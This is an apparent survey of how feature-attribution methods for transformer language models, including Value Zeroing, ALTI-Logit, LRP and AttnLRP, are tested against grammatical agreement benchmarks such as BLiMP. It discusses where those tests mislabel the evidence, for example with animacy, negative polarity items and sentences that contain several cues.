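In a transformer, information passes from one token's position to another only through attention. At each layer, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. The match between one position's query and another's key determines an attention weight. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. A small network called an MLP then processes each position separately.

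Attention weights seem to offer an explanation because they specify how much each position takes from every other. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues tested them in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), using BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They collected 4,276 items from five BLiMP sets and kept half for testing. Each item has a blank, as in *The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne*, where the choice is between *do* and *does*. The evidence can also come after the blank, as in *Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums*, where *museums* decides between *these* and *this*.

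Raw attention weights consistently did worse than random scores. A large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is small, and models often put large weights on uninformative tokens.

Mohebbi and colleagues propose Value Zeroing. For each token, the method sets the value vector to zero at one layer and leaves the query and key unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. Ordinary erasure removes the token from the input, which changes those weights. Value Zeroing then runs the rest of the layer and uses cosine distance to measure how far the vector at the blank has moved. The further it moves, the higher the token's score. Because the measurement is taken at the end of the layer, it includes the effect of the MLP, which raw attention leaves out.

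In BERT, Value Zeroing put more weight on the evidence than the attention-based alternatives did at every layer. It also outperformed them in RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Gradient methods highlighted the evidence only in the early layers. In one example, a version of BERT trained further on these tasks had to fill the blank in *The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus*. Blanking out *pictures* caused the model's confidence in the plural verb to collapse. Value Zeroing ranked *pictures* highest, while the gradient methods tended to highlight the attractor, *hat*.

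Value Zeroing uses neither the target nor the foil. It measures how much a token changes the vector at the blank, and that change may have nothing to do with grammatical number. It also scores each layer separately, so getting one score per word requires combining the layers. Mohebbi and colleagues compared the combined scores with the drop in the model's confidence when they blanked out each word. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for the further-trained version. These correlations are weak, though they were the highest of any method they tried.

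### Dividing up a logit

ALTI-Logit, the method that Ferrando and colleagues introduced, starts from the target's logit. A transformer builds its final vector by addition, with each layer's attention and MLP adding their output to a running total. The logit is the product of this final vector and the target's column in the output matrix, so it is a sum too, with one term for every addition:

logit = starting vector's part + sum of the attention parts + sum of the MLP parts

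With the attention weights held fixed, each attention part is itself a sum over positions. This shows how much each position added to the logit at each layer.

After a few layers, the vector at *cabinet* may contain information from *keys*, so its contribution to a logit may not come from *cabinet* alone. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what share of each position's vector came from each input token and divides the position's contribution accordingly. In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the second position adds 10 to a logit and the third adds 4. The word *upon* accounts for half of the second position's vector and a quarter of the third's, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6. A simpler version, Logit, skips this step and assigns each position's whole contribution to the word at that position. Neither version divides the MLP contributions among the words, so some of the logit remains unassigned.

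Ferrando and colleagues tested contrastive versions of both on nine BLiMP sets and several models. The averages below are for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Yin and Neubig used.

| Contrastive method | GPT-2 Small, all nine sets | GPT-2 XL, all nine sets | GPT-2 Small, attractor set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
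| Logit | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × input | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

On the attractor set, ALTI-Logit nearly always ranked the subject first, while the older methods had been mediocre. Tracking where each vector came from helps in these sentences, since Logit, which doesn't do this, did worse. But Logit beat ALTI-Logit on all four determiner sets in both models, and had a slightly higher average in GPT-2 XL. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that tracking is most useful when the evidence is far from the prediction.

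ALTI-Logit also has some poor results. On the negative polarity pairs, it scored 0.42 in GPT-2 Small, below the random baseline of 0.60, but 0.71 in GPT-2 XL. On the animacy pairs in GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.50, while gradient norm scored 0.75.

Both papers ran the older methods on BLiMP pairs with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, so their results allow a rough check of how well such numbers replicate. On pronouns that must match in number, contrastive gradient × input has an MRR of 0.86 in Yin and Neubig's results and 0.66 in Ferrando and colleagues'. The random baselines are almost the same, so input length can't explain the gap. Gaps this large make it risky to compare one paper's method with another's. Comparisons within a paper are safer because the same code and sentences produced both numbers.

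### Natural sentences with attractors

Ferrando and colleagues also tried natural sentences but often marked the wrong subject in them, so the results of Arras and colleagues are the ones to use.

Each of their Wikipedia sentences has one to four attractors, so always picking the last word would almost never be right for GPT-2 or Llama here, though it was right 66% of the time for the recurrent networks. A bias towards early words could still help, since subjects tend to come early and many of the inputs are short. A baseline that always picks the first noun would have measured how much.

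Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with two versions of LRP and two gradient methods. LRP needed some changes to work on transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) explains that plain gradients go wrong on transformers mainly because of attention and normalization.

Normalization divides a vector by its own standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. Gradient × input estimates the effect of shrinking a vector to zero from the effect of shrinking it slightly. For a normalization layer on its own, shrinking the vector slightly changes nothing, so the estimate is zero however important the vector is. Ali and colleagues therefore treat the standard deviation as a constant, so that the layer behaves like a simple multiplication and relevance can pass through it. They treat the attention weights as constants too.

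AttnLRP, a newer variant, drops the assumption about attention. Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and if their product has a relevance of 4, LRP passes all 4 to the value. AttnLRP passes 2 to the value and 2 to the weight, then passes the weight's share back to the query and key that produced it. A word can therefore receive relevance for supplying information or for influencing where the model takes information from. In *The keys to the cabinet*, the word *to* could receive relevance for directing attention to *keys*, even if *to* itself carries no information about number.

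The methods therefore follow different routes through the model:

| Method | Credits words for directing attention | Traces relevance back through MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | no | no |
| LRP | no | yes |
| AttnLRP | yes | yes |
| Gradient, gradient × input | yes | yes |

All six models chose the right verb form at least 92% of the time (rounded), and only the sentences a model got right count towards its scores. The table shows MRR, with the best result for each model in bold.

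| Model | Parameters | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 110 million | – | 0.64 | 0.71 | **0.72** | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| BERT large | 340 million | – | 0.52 | **0.58** | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | **0.81** | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | **0.85** | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
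| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 0.62 | 0.53 | **0.81** | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 0.56 | 0.62 | **0.76** | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit has no results for BERT because BERT normalizes its vectors at a different point, which would have required a substantial redesign of the method.

Gradient × input did badly everywhere, and in GPT-2 Small it was no better than random scores. Arras and colleagues prove that running gradient × input with certain factors held constant during the backward pass gives LRP. This change doesn't affect the model's predictions, but in GPT-2 Small it doubles the MRR, from 0.35 to 0.71. Implemented the same way, AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in the existing software.

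The plain gradient is less predictable. It was as good as any other method on BERT base but close to random on both Llama models, so testing it only on BERT would have given a misleading picture of how well it works on Llama.

### A ranking that reverses between GPT-2 and Llama

The ranking of ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP reverses between the two model families. ALTI-Logit scores higher on GPT-2 Small (0.81 to 0.63), while AttnLRP scores higher on Llama-3.2-1B (0.81 to 0.62). Each test used around 28,600 sentences, so gaps this large can't be due to chance.

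The reversal also appears with metrics other than MRR. ALTI-Logit ranked the subject among its top two tokens in 87% of sentences on GPT-2 Small and 69% on Llama-3.2-1B, while AttnLRP rose from 71% to 88%. The two methods also switch order when measured by the share of positive relevance, although LRP is narrowly the best on GPT-2 by that metric.

Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. They note that these models have mostly similar components and leave the question to future work. However, some possible causes are inconsistent with their numbers.

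Model size does not determine which of the two methods is better. Within each family, the same method is better for both the larger and the smaller model, and GPT-2 XL has more parameters than Llama-3.2-1B.

A fault in the ALTI-Logit software couldn't fully explain the reversal either. It's natural to suspect one, because Arras and colleagues had to adapt the method to Llama themselves, to handle a different kind of normalization and a form of attention in which several queries share a key. But a fault would lower only ALTI-Logit's scores, and the comparison between LRP and AttnLRP also reverses. Switching from LRP to AttnLRP lowers the MRR by 0.07 on GPT-2 Small and 0.10 on GPT-2 XL, but raises it by 0.28 on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.14 on Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.06 to 0.07 on the BERT models.

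Llama marks the beginning of a text with a special token. In the five sentences where Llama-3.2-1B most strongly preferred one verb form, ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to both this token and the subject, whereas AttnLRP concentrated on the subject. The special token may partly explain why ALTI-Logit sometimes ranked the subject second instead of first. But in 31% of all the sentences, ALTI-Logit ranked at least two tokens above the subject, so at least one of them must have been part of the sentence itself.

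Comparing LRP with AttnLRP does the most to narrow down why the results differ between the model families. The two methods differ only in their rules for multiplication and softmax, which occur mainly in attention, so the cause probably involves those operations. The subject may affect attention weights more in Llama than in GPT-2, in which case AttnLRP would be right to give it more credit in Llama. Or the approximations behind these rules may suit one architecture better. The cause may also lie partly outside attention, because Llama's MLPs multiply two signals together and GPT-2's do not.

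These possibilities have different consequences for anyone choosing a method. If the models work differently, both methods could be describing something true about each model, and the lower score would not be a fault. If the approximations cause the difference, one method is less accurate on one family. Agreement scores alone can't distinguish these cases. A good result on one family is weak evidence for another, so it makes sense to repeat the test on the model being explained.

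### What later work has tested

None of the five studies tests a model with more than 3 billion parameters, and research on agreement has mostly used small models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies agreement across a prepositional phrase in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Small size helps here because the study can compare ten copies of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random starting point.

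*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also tests methods on agreement, but has them score parts of the model, such as attention heads and MLPs, rather than input words. On agreement across a prepositional phrase, AttnLRP scored 1.23, integrated gradients 1.25 and gradient × input 1.21 (higher is better). The paper's own method, which learns its attributions, scored 1.51. Gradient × input was nearly level with AttnLRP at finding the relevant parts, although it was far behind at finding the relevant words. Its result on agreement did not carry over to addition, where it scored 0.14 against 1.19 for AttnLRP.

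Tests of input attribution on larger models have used other kinds of evidence. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests models as large as a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. It replaces the highest-scored tokens with zeros and checks whether the probability of the correct next token falls, then keeps only those tokens and checks whether the probability stays high. The test needs no grammatical rule, so it works on factual statements and questions, but unlike agreement tests, it can't show whether a method finds the subject.

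*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) still specifies the right answer in advance. It joins text from a collection of questions about stories to text from a collection of science questions, and checks whether the attribution falls on the relevant evidence rather than on the distractors. The 2,000 resulting paragraphs closely resemble the mixed documents on which LIMSSE did so well in 2018. This is a reason for caution, because LIMSSE's success at finding the right passage did not carry over to finding the right word within a sentence.

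People have to judge explanations when neither grammar nor a constructed passage provides the answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, two annotators independently classified the outcomes of attributions for language models' mistakes. They initially agreed on 71% of the 21 cases from an instruction-following benchmark. After they discussed their categories, agreement over the whole set was 88%. A test based on grammatical agreement doesn't need such judgments, and researchers could run one on a 32-billion-parameter model. The existing results for GPT-2 and Llama give little basis for predicting which method would do best there, since the ranking already changes between two models of about a billion parameters.

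## Do animacy and plurality give equally clear evidence?

Missing *respected* in *Amanda was respected by some* lowers an attribution method's score as much as missing *these* in *Eva has scared these*. This is unfair because the grammatical evidence is weaker for *respected*. *These* is a plural form, whereas *respected* favors *waitresses* over *picture* only through its meaning.

### Where number is strict and where it is loose

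Replacing *this* with *these* changes the correct noun from *child* to *children* for practically every speaker and in any context. The only complication is that *these child* could begin *these child actors*, so it is reasonable for a model that reads from left to right to give *child* some probability.

Verbs follow the form of the noun less strictly than determiners do. British speakers readily say *the team are winning*, because a team consists of several people. Linguists call this notional agreement, or agreement by meaning. Americans mostly say *the team is winning*. A rule that marks the subject as evidence would still mark *team* for either verb, but the form of *team* doesn't determine whether the verb is *are* or *is*. The natural sentences in agreement tests come from Wikipedia, which has British and American writers and so contains both patterns. Determiners still follow the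 noun's form, since people who say *the team are* also say *this team*, not *these team*.

Speakers of some dialects also accept *Suzy don't lie*. BLiMP counts it as an error because the benchmark follows mainstream American and British usage, as Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge. BLiMP also counts *Mary hugged themselves* as an error, although many people use *they* and its forms for one person. Plurality therefore gives the clearest evidence when a demonstrative determines the form of a noun, and less clear evidence when a subject determines the form of a verb or pronoun.

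### What counts as animate

English doesn't mark animacy with a word ending. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle explain in *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) that animacy shows up mainly in restrictions on which nouns go with which verbs and adjectives. For example, only animate things can think.

Some other languages mark animacy. In Yalálag Zapotec, a language of southern Mexico, a verb can take the ending *ba'*, which refers to an animal. Toosarvandani (2023) argues that if Zapotec grammar refers to animacy the way it refers to person (*I*, *you*, *she*), as it seems to, then animacy must also be a grammatical feature there. An animacy test in such a language could have evidence about as firm as the evidence *these* gives for plurality in English.

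Linguists also disagree about how many categories there are. *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy that runs from personal pronouns through humans and other animate beings to inanimate things. The hierarchy imposes hard constraints in some languages, and linguists have argued that these develop from soft tendencies found in all languages. Vihman and Nelson write in *Effects of Animacy in Grammar and Cognition* (2019) that the effects across languages require finer distinctions than animate versus inanimate. The speaker's attitude also matters. In Hanna and colleagues' example, people may treat their own dog as more animate than one they don't know.

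People can still label animacy consistently when they have a whole story to read and a yes-or-no question to answer. *Living Machines* (2020) describes an earlier collection of translated stories in which annotators marked whether each expression was animate. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.99 out of 1.

A BLiMP sentence, however, has no surrounding story, and the test depends on the verb as well as the noun. In the pair *Lisa was kissed by the boys / blouses*, *by* can also mean "next to", as in *Lisa was kissed by the fountain*, so *by the blouses* would be acceptable in a story set in a clothes shop. *Amanda was respected by some universities* is also acceptable, because universities are not alive but consist of people, like the team in *the team are*.

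The verb alone doesn't exclude *picture* either, since *Amanda respected some pictures* is acceptable, if a little odd. The verb excludes it only in combination with *was* and *by*, which make the following noun the one that does the respecting, but Yin and Neubig's rule marks only the verb.

Human judgments offer at best weak support for the same conclusion. Individual crowd workers chose the intended sentence 92% of the time on BLiMP's determiner-noun pairs and 86% of the time on the passive animacy pairs. The support is weak because the animacy figure comes from only about 100 judgments and scores vary across the determiner-noun sets.

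### Stories change animacy but not number

Hanna and colleagues tested how language models respond when a story makes an object animate. They translated 60 Dutch stories from an earlier study of human readers. In one, a girl sits next to a diamond that tells her it likes to eat erasers and sing songs. The last part describes the diamond as either *foolish* or *valuable*. Without the story, the models gave adjectives like *valuable* a higher probability, but with it, they favored adjectives like *foolish*, and the large models did so in over 90% of cases. Human readers' brain activity showed the same preference.

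A model could manage this by picking up the tone of the story and ignoring the diamond. To limit that possibility, Hanna and colleagues also built 10,000 short openings such as *The chair spoke and began to*. They compared each model's next-word probabilities after these openings with those after *The chair began to* and after the same opening about a person. In every model, from GPT-2 to a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, adding one verb moved the predictions towards those for a person. The effect varied a lot between sentences. After *The kilt commented and started to*, the most likely next word was *walk*, but after *The telephone sighed and began to*, it was *ring*.

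These results don't fit well with a rule that treats a single token as the evidence. In *The diamond was quite foolish*, the main verb is *was*, which isn't evidence of animacy. The evidence for *foolish* is spread over the whole story, so an attribution that highlights *told*, *eat* and *sing* would be sensible. By contrast, *these child* is ungrammatical even in a story about children.

Hanna and colleagues add that BLiMP can't distinguish a model that tracks animacy from one that has only learned which words tend to occur together. Either model could rely on *respected*, so a high score on the animacy pairs doesn't show that a model has a general notion of animacy.

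### Changing the verb

The BLiMP animacy pairs also make it hard to check whether the verb affects the model. As Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) point out in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, the input is the same for both sentences of a pair, so comparing them can't show what a different verb would do.

Punzo and colleagues built pairs of inputs that differ only in the verb, such as *The victim was examined by the* and *The victim was blinded by the*. An examiner is normally a person, while the cause of blindness is often a thing or event. For each input, they took the average logit of over 400 nouns for people and subtracted the average logit of over 400 nouns for things and events. A model passed a pair if this difference was positive after *examined* and negative after *blinded*.

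The four models, GPT-2 Small and three with 3 to 4 billion parameters, passed between 45% and 50% of 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% for random answers. In the pairs that a model passed, only the verb had changed, so the verb caused the reversal. This supports marking the verb as evidence better than anything in the BLiMP pairs does.

But the models failed half of the pairs, and some of these failures may not be mistakes. *The victim was blinded by the attacker* is a normal sentence, because *blinded* makes an inanimate noun more likely without requiring one, whereas *this* requires a singular noun. Building the pairs also took far more work than swapping *this* for *these*. Punzo and colleagues had one language model propose combinations of nouns and verbs, inspected them by hand, then kept only the inputs that a second model rated as plausible.

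Punzo and colleagues then searched each model for an animacy circuit, a set of internal connections that could reproduce most of the verb's effect by itself. The circuit took up 1.7% of the connections in a Qwen model and 7% to 13% in the others, which is large compared with known circuits for other tasks. The circuits also performed unevenly on other data. With inputs from BLiMP and names instead of common nouns as the continuations, GPT-2's circuit was right 5% of the time, compared with 86% for the full model. They conclude that animacy may be too graded and too dependent on context for a single circuit. The failure could also reflect the search method, since circuits found this way depend heavily on the sentences used to find them.

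Earlier work suggests that models also mix animacy with grammatical role. *Deep Subjecthood* (2021) used classifiers to predict a noun's role from the internal vectors of multilingual BERT. The classifiers were more likely to label animate nouns than inanimate nouns as the agent (the one who acts), even after controlling for the nouns' actual role.

### Looking for categories in the explanations

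All the tests so far start with a grammatical category and check whether explanations fit it. Yin and Neubig also did the reverse, sorting explanations into groups and then looking for grammatical categories in those groups.

They chose ten frequent target words for each of eight parts of speech and took 500 Wikipedia sentences for each target. For every sentence, they computed contrastive explanations of why GPT-2 would choose the target over each of 10,000 foils. Using two attribution methods, gradient norm and gradient × input, they produced 800 million explanations. They left out erasure because it would have taken too long.

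For each foil, Yin and Neubig joined its 500 explanations into one long vector. They then grouped the foils with k-means clustering, which puts vectors in the same cluster if they lie close to the same average. Two foils share a cluster if similar input words separate them from the target. For comparison, they listed the 20 nearest neighbors of the first foil in each cluster, based on the word vectors, or embeddings, that GPT-2 stores for its vocabulary.

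| Target | Some foils in the cluster | Some nearest neighbors of the first foil | Yin and Neubig's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | she, her, he, they, we | female pronouns |
| page | tabs, pages, icons, doors, teeth | tab, tabs, apps, files, browser | plural nouns |
| man | fruit, mouse, ship, water, tree, fish | fruits, meat, tomato, vegetables | singular inanimate nouns |
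| five | the, to, a, in, 1, 2 | the, a, an, it, this | words that are not numbers |

The cluster for *page* is convincing. All 20 of the foils that Yin and Neubig print can be plural nouns, including *teeth*, which doesn't end in *-s*. The neighbors of *tabs* mix singular and plural. The explanations also highlight *a*, as you would expect from the grammar, because it helps to separate *page* from plural foils.

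The cluster for *man* is harder to interpret because mice and fish are animals, and trees are alive. *Mouse* may mean the computer device and *fish* may mean food, but the cluster doesn't show which sense the model uses. "Not human" would describe the list better than "inanimate". Yin and Neubig also seem to treat only humans as animate in their user study, which uses *boy* and *dog* as an example of a word pair that differs in animacy. Punzo and colleagues limit their animate nouns to people too, but they state this restriction explicitly.

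Other labels also fit. More than half of the 20 foils, such as *water*, *sand* and *honey*, usually name substances, and such nouns rarely follow *a*. In the example that Yin and Neubig print for this cluster, the word before the blank is *a*, which could separate *man* from *water* without animacy. They also report that words for human actions, such as *invented*, distinguish people from inanimate objects. This supports their reading, but it doesn't show whether the model groups animals such as mice with people or with objects.

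The label for *five* has a similar problem, since the supposed non-numbers include 1 and 2. The paper gives two different accounts of the pronoun clusters. The main text describes clusters of pronouns that differ from the target in gender or number, but the appendix reports that no clusters matched a distinction in number.

### What the clusters can confirm

Yin and Neubig compare the clusters with nearest neighbors in order to separate the effect of linguistic distinctions from the effect of the embeddings. The mathematics of gradient × input shows that this comparison can't fully do so. If the explanation uses logits, which are products of the final vector and a column of the output matrix, the score of input token i is

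contrastive score of token i = (w_t − w_f) · aᵢ

Here w_t and w_f are the columns for the target and the foil, and the vector aᵢ describes how the final vector responds to token i. Since aᵢ is the same for every foil, only w_f varies between foils. In GPT-2, a word's column is also its embedding, so the clustering groups the embeddings but gives more weight to the differences that the 500 contexts affect.

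Suppose embeddings had just two entries, one for topic and one for number, with *tabs* at (9, 1), *tab* at (9, −1) and *teeth* at (1, 1). The nearest neighbor of *tabs* is *tab*, because they share a topic. If the context affects only number, so that aᵢ is (0, 1), then *tabs* and *teeth* get identical scores and fall into the same cluster. This cluster correctly shows that the context affects number and not topic. But number was already encoded in the embeddings, even though a list of nearest neighbors wouldn't reveal it.

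Word embeddings may also encode animacy. *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (Li, 2025) ranks nouns and pronouns by animacy using only their word embeddings, and compares the ranking with people's ratings and with grammatical patterns. The results support using embeddings as a stand-in for how people perceive animacy. A better control for Yin and Neubig's clusters would be to run k-means on the plain embeddings and see whether the same groups appear.

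Naming a cluster after looking at it is also a problem, because an analyst who can choose among "inanimate", "not human" and "substance" will nearly always find a name that fits most of the words. With 80 targets and several clusters for each, some clusters would match a textbook category even if most did not. Fixing the word lists before looking at the clusters could avoid this. Punzo and colleagues took their nouns for people from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into types. An analyst could use the same lists to measure what share of the *man* cluster is inanimate and how often a random cluster has as large a share.

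Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, also named their clusters after forming them, but then tested them. They grouped BLiMP's 67 sets by how much each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) contributed to judging the sentences. If a cluster reflects shared processing, switching off the ten most important heads for one of its sets should hurt performance on the other sets in the cluster more than on sets outside it. This held clearly for three of the six clusters they tested in BERT, and for only two of 125 random clusters.

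Even so, the clusters didn't always match linguists' categories. One cluster in BERT contained 25 sets from nine different categories. A set about animate subjects was in a cluster that Fekete and Bjerva named after binding, the rules that link pronouns to their antecedents. They also list the animacy sets under selection, the restrictions that a verb places on the meaning of its nouns, whereas BLiMP lists them under argument structure. A cluster that matches a linguistic category may therefore match only one of several ways to define that category.

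### When the evidence is a missing word

The rule for negative polarity items has a more basic fault. *Even* appears in both the acceptable and the unacceptable versions of *Even these trucks have often / ever slowed*, but Yin and Neubig justify marking it by calling it a negative polarity item that can appear only in the acceptable one.

On the standard analysis, *ever* is the negative polarity item, and it is unacceptable here because the sentence has no licensor, a word that permits such items. Warstadt and colleagues give negation and *only* as examples of licensors.

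Examples from BLiMP show that *even* does not cause the unacceptability. *The truck has ever tipped over* is just as unacceptable without it. Another BLiMP set contrasts *Only Bill would ever complain* with *Even Bill would ever complain*, using *even* because it doesn't license *ever*.

Linguists still debate what licensors have in common. A widely taught account is that they allow inferences from the general to the specific. For example, if no truck slowed, then no red truck slowed. But *only* doesn't fit neatly. If only Bill drives a car, it doesn't follow that only Bill drives a red car, because Bill's car may be blue. The account needs refining, but we can already tell that *Even these trucks have* lacks a licensor.

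Language models may not treat licensing as one phenomenon either. Fekete and Bjerva found that most of BLiMP's seven sets on negative polarity fell into a single cluster. But *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which copied internal activity between runs of a model to find the parts that matter, found no unified mechanism for negative polarity. It did find one for filler-gap dependencies, as in *what did she buy*, where *what* is the object of *buy*. The two findings are compatible, since a model can use the same heads for different sets in different ways.

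Explanations are hard to test here because the deciding fact is the absence of a word, and the evidence vector has no entry for a word that isn't there. If every entry is 0, there is no evidence token to rank, so the reciprocal rank is undefined. If every entry is 1, any explanation gets a perfect score. One could mark *these*, because *no* in its place would have licensed *ever*, but *not* after *have* would have licensed it too.

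Erasure doesn't help, because it shows the effect of removing a word, not the effect of adding *not*. A model that followed the rule perfectly might predict *often* unless a licensor came earlier in the sentence. No single word would then explain its prediction, and a faithful attribution might not score any word clearly above the others.

On these pairs in GPT-Neo, Yin and Neubig's ordinary erasure reached an MRR of 0.96, while contrastive erasure got 0.56, below the 0.63 of random scores. This low score may not mean that subtracting the foil made the explanation worse. Perhaps *even* affects both *often* and *ever* but has little to do with the choice between them, in which case contrastive erasure correctly ranked it low. ALTI-Logit's poor result on these pairs in GPT-2 Small may not be a fault either.

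A fairer test would use sentences that contain the licensor. BLiMP contains pairs such as *Those banks had not ever lied* and *Those banks had really ever lied*. Suppose the input is *Those banks had not*, the target is *ever* and the foil is *often*. Then *not* is a real evidence token, and a good contrastive explanation should show that it increases the model's preference for *ever* over *often*. Replacing *not* with *really* then shows whether that preference depends on *not*.

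## What if the model relies on a different word from the one grammar names?

Suppose a model prefers *have* to *has* after *Many people* because of the word *many*. The rule for subject-verb agreement marks *people* as the evidence token. The agreement test would then fail an explanation that correctly ranks *many* first and pass one that wrongly ranks *people* first.

### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and it can match the rule or not. All four combinations are possible.

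| Sentence | Word the model relied on | Word ranked first | Agreement test | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus | pictures | pictures | pass | yes |
| The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus | pictures | hat | fail | no |
| Many people ___ hidden away | many | many | fail | yes |
| Many people ___ hidden away | many | people | pass | no |

In the sentence about pictures, which comes from Mohebbi and colleagues, BERT relied on *pictures*, as Value Zeroing indicated, while gradient methods tended to highlight *hat*. The agreement test is right about both explanations there, but wrong about both in the hypothetical case of *many*.

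How much an agreement score reveals about faithfulness therefore depends on how often the model relies on the marked word, which the score doesn't measure.

### Sentences with more than one cue

Poerner and colleagues noticed the problem in their own data. In *few if any events in history are*, the subject is *events*, but they accept that *few* is a reasonable clue to the plural. Their test gives an explanation no credit for pointing to *few*, just as it gives none for pointing to *history*, a singular noun that could not have led the network to expect a plural verb.

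They conclude that readers should take the absolute accuracies "with a grain of salt", but that comparisons between explanation methods remain valid. That is true only if the extra cues lower every method's score by about the same amount. Suppose a network relies on the subject in 80% of sentences and on a quantifier such as *few* in the other 20%. A perfectly faithful method would score 80%. A program that ran a parser and highlighted the subject, without consulting the network, would score 100%. Extra cues are unlikely to explain the gap between LRP (90%) and gradient norm (48%) on the GRU, but they could easily explain the one-point gap between LRP and occlusion.

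Ferrando and colleagues dealt with quantifiers by dropping two of the BLiMP sets that Yin and Neubig had used. Many sentences in these sets consist of a quantifier, a noun and a verb, as in *Many people have hidden away* and *Most associations buy those libraries*, and the model could use either the quantifier or the noun. *Most* is a weaker cue than *many* because it can also take a singular verb, as in *most water is*. But they kept the set on pronoun number, which has the same problem. In *Many teenagers were helping themselves*, both *many* and *were* are extra cues.

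### Which gender cue do BERT and GPT-2 use?

If a text contains several cues, a researcher can try to find out which one the model relies on. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, did this with Wikipedia biographies, which repeatedly mention a person's gender. The model had to predict the last gendered pronoun. One text begins *Ron Masak is an American actor*, continues with *He began as a stage performer*, and reaches *much of*, where the next word is *his*. They count four cues here: *Ron*, *Masak*, *actor* and *He*.

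They sorted the texts by number of cues, from two to six, with 287 test texts in each group. They used two methods to analyze the cases in which the model chose the right pronoun.

The first was Value Zeroing, which shows how much each cue contributes to the vector at the pronoun's position. It doesn't show whether the model uses that contribution to choose between *his* and *her*.

The other method, value patching, measures the effect on the prediction:

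1. Reverse the gender of every cue, so that the text begins *Amy Willinsky is an American actress*. The new names have as many tokens as the old ones, which keeps all positions aligned. Run the model on this text and save the value vector of every token at every layer.
2. Run the model on the original text and record the probability of *his*.
3. Run it on the original text again, but replace one token's value vector at one layer with the saved vector from the reversed text. Record how far the probability of *his* falls.

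The attention weights at that layer stay the same, so the model still takes information from the same positions in the same proportions. Only the content from one token changes, from male to female. If the probability of *his* drops sharply, the model was using what that token supplied.

Both methods gave the same overall result. BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the later ones, especially the last. Training the models further on this task strengthened both patterns. To check that BERT wasn't simply responding to names, Amirzadeh and colleagues removed the surnames and replaced the first names with *he* or *she*. The Value Zeroing scores were still higher for the first cue in BERT and for the later cues in GPT-2.

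The one exception was texts with only two cues, where patching the first affected GPT-2 more than patching the second. The second cue in these texts is the surname, which doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorized information about the person from its training data. So position alone doesn't explain which cue GPT-2 relies on. The averages also hide variation, since GPT-2 used the first cue as well as the last in one of the paper's examples.

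Some of the influence that the method assigns to *He* in GPT-2 may come from earlier words. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so after a few layers the vector at *He* may already contain information from *Ron* and *actor*. Patching the value vector of *He* at a later layer replaces all of that information. This explanation is less plausible for BERT, because each of its positions can collect information from both sides, and it still favored the first cue.

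If an agreement test marks only the person's name as evidence, a perfectly faithful explanation would tend to pass on BERT and fail on GPT-2. The explanation method would then look better on BERT, even though its explanations were equally faithful on both models. Yin and Neubig's rule for pronouns avoids some of this by marking every token that refers to the same person, so *He* would count. *Actor* might not, because it describes Ron Masak and doesn't refer to him in the way a pronoun does.

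### Testing plausibility and faithfulness separately

Ding and Koehn designed their agreement test to allow for several cues, and added separate tests of faithfulness. They divide the nouns before the verb into two sets. The cue set contains every noun with the same number as the correct verb, whether or not it is the subject. The attractor set contains every noun with the opposite number. In *U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe*, the cue set is *companies* and the attractor set is *U.S.* and *Europe*. For pronouns, they divide the mentions of people by gender in the same way.

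Whether an explanation passes depends on what the model predicted:

- **The model predicts the correct form.** The highest score in the cue set must be above the highest score in the attractor set.
- **The model predicts the wrong form.** The highest score in the attractor set must be above the highest score in the cue set.

Words outside the two sets have no effect on the result. An explanation of *few if any events in history are* could give its top score to *few* and still pass, as long as *events* scored higher than *history*. This removes the penalty for explanations that correctly highlight a quantifier, but an explanation could also pass with most of its weight on an irrelevant word, such as *if*.

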